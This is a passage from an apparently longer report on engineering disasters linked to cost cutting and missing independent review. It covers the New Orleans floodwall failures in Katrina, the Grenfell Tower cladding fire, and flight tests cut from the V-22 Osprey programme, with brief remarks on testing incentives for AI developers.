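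A gap can add a large load to the wall. Water 7 feet deep pushes on each foot of the wall's length with a force of about 1,500 pounds. If a gap lets the water reach another 7 feet down the pile, the depth doubles and the force quadruples to about 6,100 pounds. The net increase is smaller, because soil was already pressing on the buried part. But the gap also cuts the levee in two, leaving only the half on the dry side to hold the wall back.

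### From the test to a design rule

Jackson's recommendation was fairly cautious. He proposed keeping the long-term calculation but lowering its safety factor from 1.5 to 1.2. For 7 feet of water, this gave a depth of 28 feet, 5 feet deeper than the test wall. He also noted that the Corps had built the test wall at the foot of a levee to save money, whereas most I-walls stand on the crown. The Corps' research laboratory, the Waterways Experiment Station, was to study the difference with another computer model.

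The Division sent draft rules to the New Orleans District in December 1987, six months before Jackson's report came out. Two weeks later, staff from both offices met and agreed to apply the rules to the three canals because of the "high potential for savings".

The final version, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sheet Pile Wall Design Criteria* (1989), went further than Jackson had and dropped the long-term calculation for hurricane walls that would not face significant waves. It also required the buried depth to be at least about 2.5 to 3 times the height of the water, because the short-term calculation alone could produce very shallow piles. For 7 feet of water, that minimum is 17.5 to 21 feet, compared with Jackson's 28, although weak soil could require more. The test wall had a ratio of about 2.9 when Jackson thought it was close to failure.

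The Division told designers to use engineering judgement, warned that they could estimate a wall's real movement only "with limited accuracy", and limited the rule to walls in soft clay. But District engineers had reported in 1977 that a layer of buried beach sand ran beneath the canals and could allow "excessive and dangerous" upward water pressure. Sand drains quickly, so the argument about short loads on clay does not apply to it.

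Woolley and Shabman compared successive designs for the two places where the London Avenue walls later broke. The depths below are measured from a reference level near sea level down to the pile's tip. The pile's full length is in brackets.

| Design | North breach site | South breach site |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, levee board, old rule | 31 feet (45) | 46 feet (60) |
| 1989, Corps, new rule | 11.4 feet (26) | T-wall |
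| 1990, levee board, lower flood standard | 24 feet (37.5) | 27 feet (41) |
| 1993, Corps, as built | 16 feet (31) | 16 feet (31) |

Rogers and colleagues summarise the change in the piles as 17 feet instead of 31 to 46. They put the saving at about $100 million, but that figure probably covers more than shorter piles. Woolley and Shabman derived a similar sum by comparing an early estimate of $200 million to $250 million for walls on all three canals with a later one of $107 million. They attributed the difference to all the design and construction economies combined. The south breach site also lost a T-wall that the Corps had planned there in 1989.

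### How the walls failed

At about 6:30 a.m. on 29 August 2005, a section of the 17th Street wall began to move. The water stood at 7 to 8 feet, about 5 feet below the top of the wall. Water filled the gap behind the leaning piles, and by 9:00 the wall and part of the levee had collapsed. The breach grew to 450 feet across.

The London Avenue Canal floodwalls broke on the east side between 6:00 and 7:00 and on the west side between 7:00 and 8:00, with the water more than 4 feet below the design level. Sand also contributed to these failures. EMC Consultants' *Peer Review Report London Avenue Canal I-wall Load Test* (2007) explained that a gap gives water an easy path down the face of the wall. The east breach poured sand as well as water into the neighbouring streets.

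Similar I-walls on the Orleans Avenue Canal survived, partly by luck. Several agencies had failed to agree on how to finish a 100-foot stretch beside a pumping station, so the bank there was 5 or 6 feet lower than the walls. Water spilled through the low stretch and relieved the pressure on the rest of the walls.

Rogers and colleagues blame the three canal breaches for at least $27 billion in direct property damage. That looks too high, because the foreword to Woolley and Shabman's report gives nearly $28 billion for all of greater New Orleans, where about 50 breaches opened that day. Woolley and Shabman also judged that much of the city would have flooded from breaches along a canal farther east even if these walls had held. Still, Rogers and colleagues attribute hundreds of deaths to water from the 17th Street breach alone.

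The shorter piles probably contributed most at London Avenue, where the older design would have put the tips 15 and 30 feet deeper. Their effect at 17th Street is less clear, because when the Division checked that design in 1990, the new minimum mostly gave about the same depth as the old long-term rule. Even where the old rule required deeper piles, the reasons were unrelated to a gap. Deeper piles would have protected the city against a danger their designers had not considered, much as Clark Eldridge's deep trusses would have at Tacoma.

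### The missing outside review

No one outside the Corps reviewed the E-99 test. The Waterways Experiment Station had a standing board of outside experts on soil and foundations until 1978, when the government ended it to save money. J. David Rogers argued in Missouri University of Science and Technology's *Flood damage after Katrina could have been prevented, expert says* (2015) that an external board checking the wall designs might have prevented the flooding.

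Nobody can know whether such a board would have thought of the gap, but an outsider could easily have seen that the evidence was weak. The Corps had tested one depth of pile, in one soil, at the foot of a levee, and the test wall had come close to failing. A few days of consultants' time would have cost very little compared with a construction programme worth over $100 million.

The Corps' internal review produced one objection. In August 1990 the Division's chief of engineering reviewed the 17th Street design and asked for piles at least three times as deep as the height of the water, because of the "critical nature of this project". The District's design called for 2.5 times. Its engineers replied that they had unusually good soil data and that the levee had stood for more than 30 years. The Division dropped its objection except along one stretch, where it required deeper piles. The local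 levee board had already hired a contractor to drive piles on the east bank before the Division objected, so, as with the Boston epoxy, the reviewer was questioning work that others had already committed to.

Woolley and Shabman considered this dispute minor, and the numbers support that view. The Division argued about how strictly to apply its own rule but did not re-examine the test behind it. In this report's terms, the Division had technical authority but could not offer independent review.

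### Gates or walls

For years after Katrina, much of the argument over blame concerned an earlier choice between gates and higher floodwalls. The Corps had wanted to put gates at the mouths of two of the canals to keep out water from the lake, but the Orleans Levee Board, the local body that shared the cost, wanted higher walls along all three.

The board had practical reasons for opposing the gates. Once closed, they would keep the city's pumps from pushing a hurricane's heavy rain into the lake. The proposed gates, which would swing shut by themselves as the lake rose, were also a new design. Rogers and colleagues, drawing on an earlier state investigation, report that the gates had failed in a model test that board members attended.

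The board also had financial reasons to prefer walls. The Corps estimated that gates would cost $9.1 million at London Avenue and $15.1 million at Orleans Avenue, and that walls would cost $43.8 million at each. It offered to pay only 70% of the cheaper option, or about $17 million for the two canals. If Congress ordered walls on the usual terms, the federal share would be about $62 million. The board hired a lobbyist, and in 1991 Congress ordered the walls and a 70% federal share. The Corps had itself recommended walls at 17th Street, where they cost almost the same as gates.

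After the storm, Corps officials told reporters that the levee board had blocked the gates and forced them to use a fallback plan. *Protecting New Orleans*, an early Congressional Research Service report, also attributed the choice of walls to the project's local sponsors. An independent investigation that Raymond Seed, Robert Bea and J. David Rogers led in 2006 called the gates "the superior technical solution" and blamed "dysfunctional interaction" between the levee board and the city's water board for preventing them.

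In the 2015 paper, Seed and Rogers, with two co-authors, conceded that their earlier conclusions "may have been both historically and logically flawed". They had since read the minutes of the levee board's meetings. The Corps had presented gates and walls as equally effective, and its staff had attended nearly all the meetings and knew about the lobbying. The four found no sign that the board had acted irresponsibly over the two canals that failed. The paper isn't neutral, because one co-author, H. J. Bosworth, wrote from an address at Levees.org, a campaign group that has long held the Corps responsible. But Woolley and Shabman, whom the Corps paid, give much the same account of events.

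The board did care about cost. It shelved the 1986 London Avenue design as too expensive, and its engineers called the Corps' standards "too stringent" in their 1990 plan. But even this cheaper plan had deeper piles than the Corps later built. Choosing walls left nearly 11 more miles of defences exposed to the lake, and the board shares responsibility for that. Once Congress had ordered the walls, however, the Corps decided how to build them. In 2008 a federal judge, Stanwood Duval, held the Corps responsible for the collapses, but a 1928 law protected it from paying damages.

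Both sides had also passed over a design that met both needs: gates with extra pumps at the lakefront. In 1984 the Corps estimated that this would cost $124 million, not much more than the $107 million it later estimated for the walls. But engineers doubted that the two sets of pumps would work well together, and the levee board would have had to pay for the new ones.

Woolley and Shabman found no evidence that the engineers believed they were trading safety for money. The Division thought extra depth added nothing, so it believed it could save money without reducing safety. They also found no sign that anyone had fully examined the two decisions together, even though the first exposed many more miles of wall to storm surge and the second made the wall shallower. Methods for calculating such risks were still new outside fields like nuclear power, but Woolley and Shabman did not accept that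 as a full explanation, because the engineers would have known the basic idea of reliability.

### After Katrina

The US Army Corps of Engineers repaired the breached I-walls with T-walls and put gates at the mouths of all three canals, with large pumps beside them. Permanent gates and pumps followed in 2018. *ETL 1110 2 575*, a later Corps technical letter on existing I-walls, acknowledges that gaps contributed to several breaches. ENR's *Levee and Floodwall Load Test Is Handled With Extreme Care* describes the Corps' first load test on an active flood defence, a heavily instrumented 150-foot section of canal levee and I-wall. The Corps commissioned a peer review for the London Avenue load test from EMC Consultants, an outside firm.

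In the Water Resources Development Act of 2007, Congress required independent panels to review the Corps' studies for projects costing more than $45 million, with some exceptions. Under a separate section on the design and construction of flood defences, the Corps' chief must bring in independent experts where public safety requires it, and must consider whether failure would threaten lives and whether the design lacks redundancy. That section is more relevant to the problem at London Avenue, where the danger lay in a design rule and not in the original study. The chief has to consider the experts' advice but can reject it. In 2014 Congress raised the cost threshold for reviewing studies to $200 million, in a law meant partly to speed up projects.

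On 29 August 2021, exactly 16 years after Katrina, Hurricane Ida tested the rebuilt system, which had cost about $14.5 billion. The levees and floodwalls held, although the storm cut power to the whole city and flooded communities outside the system. Ida was a serious test, but it passed to the west and brought a lower surge to New Orleans than Katrina had.

The defences also lose height as the soft ground beneath them settles. In 2025, researchers from Tulane University and their colleagues published satellite measurements showing that some sections were sinking faster than the sea was rising. Congress authorised raising the levees further in 2022, but the work depends on later appropriations, as the original project did.

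## The cladding of Grenfell Tower, 2012 to 2017

Grenfell Tower was a 23-storey block of public housing in west London. Builders replaced the zinc cladding in its design with cheaper aluminium panels, and nobody on the project found out how the new panels would burn. The Army Corps had at least tested its shorter piles before it adopted them, though it misread the result. Just before 1 a.m. on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen. It spread to the cladding and climbed to the roof in less than half an hour, and 72 people died.

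The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, traced the refurbishment in Volume 4 of its final report. It found that the cladding panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. The panels formed a rainscreen, an outer layer that keeps the weather off the insulation behind it, with an air gap between the two. Each panel was 4 millimetres thick, with two thin aluminium skins around a core of polyethylene, the plastic in carrier bags, which gives off about as much heat per kilogram as petrol when it burns.

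### A project over budget

The borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower, and the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO) ran it. In 2011 the council was planning a school and leisure centre next door, and officials didn't want the tower to look shabby beside them. Later they also aimed to improve its insulation. The council set aside £6 million from selling basements in Chelsea.

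The TMO hired Studio E, the school's architects, without a competition. European rules required one for design contracts above £174,000, so the TMO and Studio E postponed part of the fee to keep the early bills under that limit. Studio E had never clad a residential tower, and its architects later accepted that it would probably not have qualified in an open competition.

Artelia, the cost consultant, estimated the work at £7.8 million in June 2012 and £9.6 million by December. In September, Artelia and Studio E told the TMO to raise the budget or find savings, possibly through "value engineering". The inquiry said the industry uses the term as "little more than a euphemism for reducing cost". Construction Management's *Grenfell* reports that Paul Dunkerton, a project manager for the TMO, denied that the term meant cost cutting. It also notes that Dunkerton was a carpenter by trade and had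 never managed a large, complex refurbishment. The records support the inquiry's view, because value engineering is supposed to preserve what a part does, and nobody discussed what the panels had to do in a fire.

The TMO had planned to use Leadbitter, the school's builder, which priced the tower work at £12.6 million in January 2013. In April Artelia advised the TMO to keep Leadbitter but to stop and rethink the project. Laura Johnson, the council's housing director, was in a dispute with Leadbitter over the school's final bill and favoured a new tender for the tower. The TMO came to agree with her and wanted advice that supported a new tender.

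Artelia, the TMO's consultant, rewrote its recommendation twice and replaced most of its criticism of the TMO with criticism of Leadbitter. One Artelia employee described the first rewrite as "political lubrication", and a TMO manager later wrote of having to twist the firm's arms "quite hard". The advice concerned procurement rather than fire safety, but the rewrites show how little a consultant could restrain the client paying for its advice. The TMO dropped Leadbitter in June, and the council raised the budget to about £9.7 million in July.

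### From zinc to aluminium

Leadbitter had already suggested aluminium panels to save up to £300,000. Studio E considered the cladding an obvious place to save money but still preferred zinc for its looks. In January 2014 it specified zinc panels with an aluminium honeycomb core and asked bidders to price aluminium composite as an alternative.

The firms that sold and fitted cladding had their own reasons to prefer the composite. According to Grenfell Tower Inquiry evidence in Volume 2, Arconic sold its Reynobond panels to CEP, a fabricator, which folded them and sold them to Harley, the cladding contractor. CEP promoted Reynobond because it hoped to get the fabrication work, and Harley knew the product from earlier towers. In an email quoted in Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week nine*, Harley's salesman, Mark Harris, wrote that the saving "could potentially be over £500k".

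Three builders bid for the main contract, all above budget. The TMO favoured Rydon. The TMO's solicitors had warned it not to negotiate with a single bidder before awarding the contract, but on 13 March 2014 it sent Rydon a spreadsheet and asked for about £800,000 of savings. The two sides met five days later for what a TMO director called an "offline" conversation, and nobody kept a record. Rydon had just discovered that it had underpriced its bid by £212,000, so it needed to find more than £1 million of savings.

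Harley told Rydon how much four alternative panels would save compared with its £3.7 million price for the specified façade. Rydon then gave the TMO lower savings figures in a document headed "Cladding VE Options".

| Panel and fixing | Saving Harley offered Rydon | Saving Rydon offered the TMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc, cassette | £157,385 | £100,406 | £56,979 |
| Zinc, riveted | £279,764 | £202,372 | £77,392 |
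| Aluminium composite, cassette | £419,627 | £293,368 | £126,259 |
| Aluminium composite, riveted | £576,973 | £376,175 | £200,798 |

Two Rydon managers accepted in effect that the firm meant to keep the difference to cover its pricing error. The difference on riveted aluminium would have covered nearly all of the error. American federal contracts also let a builder keep part of a saving, but the client knows how much. The TMO did not know that aluminium, which Rydon was recommending, was the option Rydon stood to gain most from.

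The TMO chose aluminium cassettes, which saved £293,368. About £193,000 of that came from the change of metal, based on the figure for zinc cassettes on the same list. Zinc would not have guaranteed safety, because manufacturers also bonded zinc skins to composite cores, and the core mattered more than the metal.

### Why cassettes burned worse

A riveted panel is a flat sheet fixed through its face to rails on the wall. A cassette is a shallow tray that hooks onto the rails and hides the fixings. A fabricator makes it by cutting grooves through the panel's back skin and most of its core, then folding the edges back.

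The shape probably makes a fire worse because the grooves expose polyethylene along the folds, and the folded sides put more of it in the air gap, where heat builds up. The tray can also hold melting plastic while it burns, instead of letting it drip away.

Long before the refurbishment, Arconic had evidence that its cassette panels performed worse in fire than its riveted ones. In French laboratory tests around the end of 2004, the riveted panels earned class B on a European scale that runs from A1, the best, to F. The cassettes burned so fiercely that they did not qualify for a class. The riveted panels were not safe either, and by the end of 2013 Arconic had decided it could claim only class E for both forms.

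At Grenfell, the council's planners insisted on cassettes because they looked better. Rydon had pushed for rivets because they were more profitable, and they would have saved the TMO another £83,000. On this one point, the cheaper option was probably less dangerous. The planners gave formal approval in September 2014.

### Who was checking fire safety

Building regulations required the tower's outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Government guidance offered two main ways to comply. A designer could choose materials that each met a set standard, or a laboratory could build a large section of the wall and set fire to it. Most witnesses involved in the design either thought the project had followed the first route or didn't know which route it had followed.

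Each firm had a reason to think someone else was checking whether the materials were suitable. The contract made Rydon responsible for the whole design, so by the time the aluminium panels were chosen, Studio E's lead architect, Bruce Sounes, considered the suitability of materials to be Rydon's job. Rydon employed nobody with the expertise to judge the panels. It assumed they were acceptable because it had used similar ones elsewhere, and it expected building control, the council department that enforces the regulations, to catch any problem. Harley's designer did not think reading product certificates was part of the job. At building control, John Hoban was reassured by the involvement of a specialist fire engineer, Exova.

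Exova never finished its fire strategy for the refurbished tower. It left the external walls for a later version, which nobody pressed it to write. Terence Ashton, who led the work, had no formal qualification in fire engineering and believed throughout that the panels were zinc. Rydon repeatedly said it would appoint its own fire engineer but never did.

In 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, issued a certificate for Reynobond panels. In April 2014 Arconic's saleswoman sent it to Harley, which passed it to Rydon, which passed it to Studio E. None of these three firms studied the section on fire, and Hoban read only the first page.

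A careful reader of the certificate would have learned that Reynobond also came with a fire-retardant core, which Sounes did not know until the night of the fire. The certificate's fire rating did not cover polyethylene-core panels in "smoke silver", the colour the planners approved. But the certificate wrongly suggested that Reynobond panels in general could be treated as Class 0, the British rating that the guidance required for the surface of a tall building. Someone who only skimmed it would have been reassured. The project had several checks on paper, but the certificate could mislead everyone who carried them out, which made it a potential common cause of failure.

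### Missed chances to stop the substitution

The first good opportunity to identify the fire risk came in January 2014, when Studio E wrote the specification. The guidance warned that combustible cladding could be dangerous on tall buildings, but Studio E did not check its chosen materials against the guidance or ask Exova to review them.

Studio E asked Exova about the wall that September, when the strategy was clearly incomplete. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Ashton should at least have warned the client about the gap in the strategy. A competent fire engineer who asked what the panels contained would have learned that they contained polyethylene, and this check probably had the best chance of stopping the substitution.

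On 12 November 2014 Claire Williams, the TMO's project manager, asked Rydon whether the new cladding was fire retardant. Williams had recently attended a talk about Lakanal House, a London tower where six people died in a fire in 2009. Simon Lawrence, Rydon's contracts manager, apparently never answered, and Williams did not follow up. Harley placed its first order for the panels four months after Williams asked.

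By the following March, people on the project were writing about the panels' behaviour in a fire as if it were common knowledge. Harley still had three of its four orders to place when its design manager, Daniel Anketell-Jones, wrote in a discussion about barriers in the air gap that "the ACM will be gone rather quickly in a fire!" ACM stands for aluminium composite material. Anketell-Jones later said he meant only that the metal would melt, but the inquiry concluded that he knew the panels could burn.

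Rydon and Harley had also seen fire-damaged panels at Taplow House, a tower on London's Chalcots Estate that they had clad in similar material. A flat there burned in January 2012. The heat melted and warped the panels, but barriers around the windows kept the fire from spreading further. Ray Bailey, who ran Harley, accepted that the firm should have applied that lesson to the windows at Grenfell.

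Building control had the most technical authority. The council had a legal duty to reject plans that would break the regulations, and it could order an owner to remove unlawful work. But Hoban had never dealt with the recladding of an occupied tower, and he did not examine the external wall properly. The department issued a completion certificate in 2016.

### Testers and certifiers paid by manufacturers

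Manufacturers paid the BBA to certify their products. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), the country's leading fire-testing laboratory, belonged to the government until 1997 and then relied partly on testing fees. Manufacturers could take their business elsewhere, so both bodies had a financial reason to accommodate them. Outside evaluators of AI models can face a similar conflict of interest.

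Arconic did not give the BBA the poor results for cassettes, and the BBA issued a certificate that covered both forms. When Arconic later failed to answer requests for updated information, the BBA left the certificate in place. Moore-Bick's panel found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger and that the BBA's incompetence had helped it succeed. Arconic denies misleading anyone and says its product was legal to sell.

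The insulation behind the panels also had a misleading test record. Celotex, which made most of it, had BRE test a wall containing the foam in May 2014. The wall included extra fire-resistant boards in places where they would help it pass, and BRE's report did not mention them. The inquiry panel found that Celotex had behaved dishonestly, with the complicity of BRE staff. Kingspan, which supplied a small part of the foam at Grenfell, had spent years selling its product for tall buildings based on a test of an older version.

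Manufacturers could choose which test results to submit and publish, so a buyer who saw one successful test had no way to know about the failed ones. This was a greater weakness than the payment arrangements, since many laboratories charge fees and still report everything they see.

The government had also withheld a test result. In July 2001 BRE built a large test wall for the government from aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. Within about five minutes, flames had risen well above the top of the wall. The panels had met Class 0 because the small laboratory tests behind that rating mainly expose a panel's face to heat, and aluminium shields the core for a while. The test showed that a very dangerous product could meet the official standard, but officials left Class 0 in the guidance. After the Lakanal House inquests in 2013, the coroner asked ministers to clarify the guidance on external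 fire spread. Ministers still had not finished doing so in June 2017.

BRE repeated this kind of test for the government in the summer of 2017. Walls with polyethylene-cored panels failed in under nine minutes, whether the insulation behind them was foam or non-combustible stone wool. Nobody had commissioned such a test for Grenfell's wall, although the regulations had allowed designers to do so.

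### Cost cutting, dishonesty and weak regulation

The tower had aluminium panels because of cost cutting. Without it, Studio E would very probably have got its zinc honeycomb, and the fire would probably not have climbed the building as it did. The pressure to save money also made the choice harder to reopen, because Lawrence feared that the whole project might collapse if the planners refused aluminium.

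Cost-cutting explains much less about the other dangerous features. Studio E specified Celotex foam before Rydon's savings exercise. Some of the Kingspan foam was used because of schedule pressure. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 10* reported a substitution that avoided a delay of four working days. Nobody offered the TMO the choice of a fire-retardant core, so it did not knowingly reject one to save money.

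Arconic chose to offer combustible panels. Inside Housing's *Grenfell cladding manufacturer offered combustible product unless ‘forced’ not to, inquiry hears* reported that a salesman for a rival manufacturer complained in an email that Arconic "won't change their core until they are forced to". The salesman was not a neutral witness, because he had lost business to the cheaper panels, but his account fits what Arconic knew from its own tests.

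The manufacturers' dishonesty mattered even though the project's staff hardly read the certificate, because Bailey and building control both relied on its Class 0 rating. An accurate certificate might also have kept the panels off the earlier towers that gave Rydon and Harley their confidence.

Weak regulation had the widest effect. After the fire, officials found similar cladding on hundreds of tall buildings in England with different owners, architects and builders, so one TMO's budget cannot explain them all. The saving created the danger at Grenfell, but the same search for savings would have been fairly harmless if the rules had barred polyethylene cores from tall buildings. Rydon could still have saved the client money by offering aluminium with a safer core.

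### The inquiry's recommendations and the law by late 2026

Moore-Bick's panel made 58 recommendations in September 2024. The central one was to create a single construction regulator, which would license builders of high-rise blocks and take over the certification of products. Each certificate would include all the test results that supported it. Manufacturers would also have to give the regulator a product's full test history, and that requirement would have exposed Arconic's cassette results. The panel also wanted the law to protect the title of fire engineer, and to require a strategy from a registered fire engineer before work starts on a high-risk building and again when it finishes.

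In February 2025 the government accepted 49 recommendations in full and nine in principle. It agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test and certify products. Ministers argued that the regulator would then be checking its own certificates. The objection is reasonable, but the refusal leaves testing with bodies that manufacturers pay, so the reform depends on how strictly the regulator supervises those bodies.

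Most of the rules that would now catch a substitution like Grenfell's were in place before the panel published its final report. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator, which must approve the design of a high-rise residential building before construction starts, and any major changes to the design after that. The regulator chooses who carries out these checks, so developers can no longer choose a lenient inspector.

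Changes since the report have been mainly administrative. Responsibility for fire safety moved to the housing ministry (MHCLG) in April 2025, and the Building Safety Regulator became a separate body in January 2026. Creating the single regulator requires further legislation, which the government originally scheduled for between 2026 and 2028. MHCLG's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Government Progress Report* (2026) was published in May, and two more updates were planned for the year. Officials last revised the public tracker, Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), in October 2026. A separate bill would speed up the removal of flammable cladding and make it a crime to obstruct repairs, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*.

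Business Quarter's *Government launches independent review of building safety* (2026) reported in December that a legally required independent review would examine whether the reforms were working. The review will cover the Building Safety Regulator and the oversight of construction products.

Nobody has yet faced trial over the refurbishment. Police have sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations, including the council and the housing ministry (Designing Buildings, *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS*, 2026). The possible charges include manslaughter and fraud, though the ministry is immune from prosecution. Charging decisions are expected before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire (The Week, *A timeline of Grenfell*, 2026).

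## Flight tests cut from the V-22 Osprey programme

The US Navy planned thorough flight tests of the V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft it was developing for the Marine Corps, but managers cut most of one important series to save money and time. In April 2000 an Osprey rolled over and crashed as it came in to land at Marana, Arizona, killing 19 Marines. Some of the cancelled tests would have explored the kind of descent it was flying.

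### Tilt-rotors and vortex ring state

The Osprey has a large rotor at each wingtip. The rotors point upwards for take-off and landing, and the aircraft flies like a helicopter. Once it is airborne, the pods holding the engines and rotors tilt forward and the rotors act as propellers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft Program* (2012), the Marine version can carry 24 troops at about 250 knots, much faster than the helicopters it replaced.

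A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. An aircraft that descends steeply with little forward speed sinks into its own downwash. In this condition, called vortex ring state, air circulates around the rotor in a ring instead of flowing downwards, and the rotor suddenly loses lift. Adding power is a natural response, but it makes the problem worse. The pilot has to gain forward speed and fly out into undisturbed air.

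Military helicopter pilots learn about this in basic training, and a strong vibration usually warns them. If it happens close to the ground, a helicopter typically lands hard but upright. The Navy and Marine Corps recorded six such helicopter accidents between 1988 and early 2001, and only one destroyed the aircraft.

The Osprey's rotors are side by side, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it, which rolls the aircraft over. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, four outside experts whom the defence secretary appointed in December 2000, explained how a pilot could trigger this by accident. At low speed the Osprey turns by tilting one rotor forwards and the other back. When the aircraft is close to vortex ring state, that can push one rotor into it before the other. If the pilot or the automatic controls then try to level the wings, the roll can get worse.

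### What the managers cut

The Osprey's development flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule, partly because the aircraft needed modifications and unplanned maintenance. *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to the defence secretary from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how managers tried to catch up.

One series of tests examined how the aircraft handled at various speeds, weights and rates of descent. Managers cut the planned test conditions from 103 to 49 "for cost and schedule recovery", and pilots flew only 33. The 16 conditions they did not fly were all at high weight and at speeds of 0, 40 or 80 knots, which is roughly how a loaded transport flies as it comes in to land. GAO gave no figure for the money saved.

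The managers also proposed to replace some flights with simulator sessions. But a simulator can reproduce only what engineers understand well enough to program. The Navy's operational testers reported that the contractor's simulator did not reproduce the loss of control in a fast descent. It did show that a pilot in level flight at about 40 knots could be descending at more than 3,000 feet per minute within three seconds of pulling the thrust lever fully back.

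In November 1999 the Osprey entered its operational evaluation, in which military crews fly realistic missions to test whether an aircraft is fit for service. It was not ready for all of these missions. The DoD Inspector General's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Aircraft* (2000) lists 22 major deficiencies that the Navy waived for the evaluation, while GAO counted 21 waiver requests. For example, the aircraft was unreliable, and the Navy had not cleared it to fly in icing conditions or perform air combat manoeuvres. The Navy also waived 24 lesser deficiencies, which it planned to fix only if it got extra money.

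The waivers postponed the requirements until later tests, most of which would follow the planned decision on full-rate production. The Navy executive responsible for the programme requested the waivers and still certified the aircraft as ready for evaluation. The director of air warfare on the Navy's headquarters staff approved them in September 1999. Both officials worked for the service that was buying the aircraft. The Navy told the Inspector General that none of the deficiencies was major, although its own test team had called them major.

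A revised test plan in 1999 also cut the number of main questions about the Osprey's effectiveness from seven to four. It dropped separate questions about amphibious operations, special-operations-capable Marine units and working with other services. The Navy relaxed some requirements too. For example, it raised the maximum length of a short take-off run on land from 500 feet to 3,000.

None of the waivers concerned vortex ring state, so they did not lead directly to the Marana crash, but they show how the programme treated unfinished work. The deleted descent tests were more relevant to the crash, and managers could delete them without a waiver by changing the plan.

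### The crash at Marana

Two Ospreys were approaching Marana's airfield at night as part of the operational evaluation. The lead pilot had started descending late and had a tailwind, so the pair descended faster than normal. To slow down, the lead pilot tilted the rotors upwards at the maximum rate without signalling. The second pilot began doing the same 11 seconds later and struggled to stay in position. The second aircraft climbed at more than 800 feet per minute, then dropped at more than 3,900.

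The Osprey went out of control at about 300 feet, while flying at 40 knots and sinking at over 2,000 feet per minute. At that rate it was less than nine seconds from impact. It hit the ground nose down and upside down.

Military investigators concluded that descending quickly at low forward speed had most likely put the aircraft into vortex ring state, stalled its rotor blades, or both. They named the lead crew's poor coordination and awareness as a contributing factor. They could not entirely exclude the wake of the lead aircraft, because developmental testers had made only four formation flights, totalling 11.7 hours. Nobody found a mechanical or electrical fault that contributed to the crash.

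The preliminary flight manual contained a warning against descending faster than 800 feet per minute at speeds below 40 knots. The crew far exceeded that rate, but the review panel doubted that they understood the danger. Three of the four pilots in the two aircraft came from the CH-53 helicopter, whose manual had no such limit. All four had fewer than 100 hours in the Osprey.

The manual's warning about vortex ring state appeared under the heading "Settling with Power" and never used the term "vortex ring state". Naval pilots call vortex ring state "power settling" and use "settling with power" to mean a shortage of engine power. The Army uses the two terms the other way round, and both the engineer who wrote the warning and the safety analyst who recorded the hazard in 1995 had trained as Army pilots. The analyst rated a loss of rotor lift as potentially catastrophic but unlikely and listed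 training as the remedy, but did not mention that the aircraft might roll.

### Would the deleted tests have prevented it?

Before the crash, test pilots had flown ten test points below 40 knots, seven of them beyond the descent limit of 800 feet per minute. They flew above 10,000 feet to leave room to recover. The operational testers said they could work within the limit, and the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the Navy's aircraft programmes, decided not to explore further. After the crash, NAVAIR ordered a full investigation of fast descents. By early 2001, pilots had flown 57 more test points and entered full vortex ring state seven times.

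| | Airspeed | Descent, feet per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the manual | below 40 knots | 800 |
| Most extreme tests before the crash | 8 knots | 1,700 |
| | 40 knots | 1,600 |
| Marana aircraft as it lost control | 40 knots | over 2,000 |
| Full vortex ring state in later tests | below 40 knots | 2,600 to 3,900 |

The 800-foot limit was fairly cautious, because pilots in the later tests had to descend more than three times as fast before the aircraft fully entered vortex ring state. The engineers had set a reasonable limit without knowing what would happen to an aircraft that went far beyond it. A pilot trained on helicopters would have expected vibration and, at worst, a hard landing, but the Osprey could roll over with little warning.

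More testing could have revealed this at a safe height. The Navy's operational testers reported that "incomplete developmental testing" of fast descents had left the manual without an adequate warning for pilots. Better information could have led to a clearer manual, more realistic training and a cockpit alarm, any of which might have made the crew break off the approach.

The deleted tests could plausibly have prevented the crash, but it is hard to support a stronger claim. GAO did not say which descent rates the original plan covered, and tests that stopped at 1,700 feet per minute would probably have found nothing. The crew also broke an existing limit, at night, while trying to keep up with another aircraft. Putting the existing warning in the right place, with an explanation, would have cost almost nothing and might have helped as much as the tests.

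NAVAIR's decision to stop testing was also normal for the time. The Pentagon's testing director observed that other military helicopter programmes had left this area unexplored and relied on general restrictions. This approach was more reasonable for a conventional helicopter than for an aircraft with a rotor at each wingtip. As at Tacoma, engineers applied accepted practice to a design that behaved differently from earlier ones.

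### Why managers postpone hard tests

GAO had seen the same pattern in many weapons programmes. A failed test made a programme look less attractive and exposed it to budget cuts, so managers "had incentives to postpone difficult tests" and to limit open discussion of the results. The review panel wrote that Pentagon testing had become largely a "report card" for possible cutbacks or cancellation. As a result, engineers no longer did enough testing simply to learn how a design behaved.

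The Osprey's managers had particular reason to worry about funding, because the defence secretary had decided in 1989 that the aircraft was unaffordable and tried to cancel it. Congress had kept it alive. The Inspector General found that officials accepted a higher risk of production problems because a delay might lose them their funding. In early 2000 they were aiming for a production decision in October, two months ahead of the official schedule.

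The programme's managers also had no financial reserve for surprises, and the panel reported that getting more money through the Pentagon's budget process took two years. A manager who needed money sooner had to take it from something already in the plan. Tests are an easy choice because the manager benefits immediately, nobody can see what an unflown test would have found, and any harm comes later, usually to other people.

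The recorded reasons for cutting the tests were cost and schedule, and no document that GAO or the panel cited shows a manager deleting a test for fear of the result. But even a manager who cuts tests only to save time will find it easiest to drop the ones most likely to cause trouble. Any developer that schedules the tests of its own product, as AI companies do, faces the same temptation.

### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

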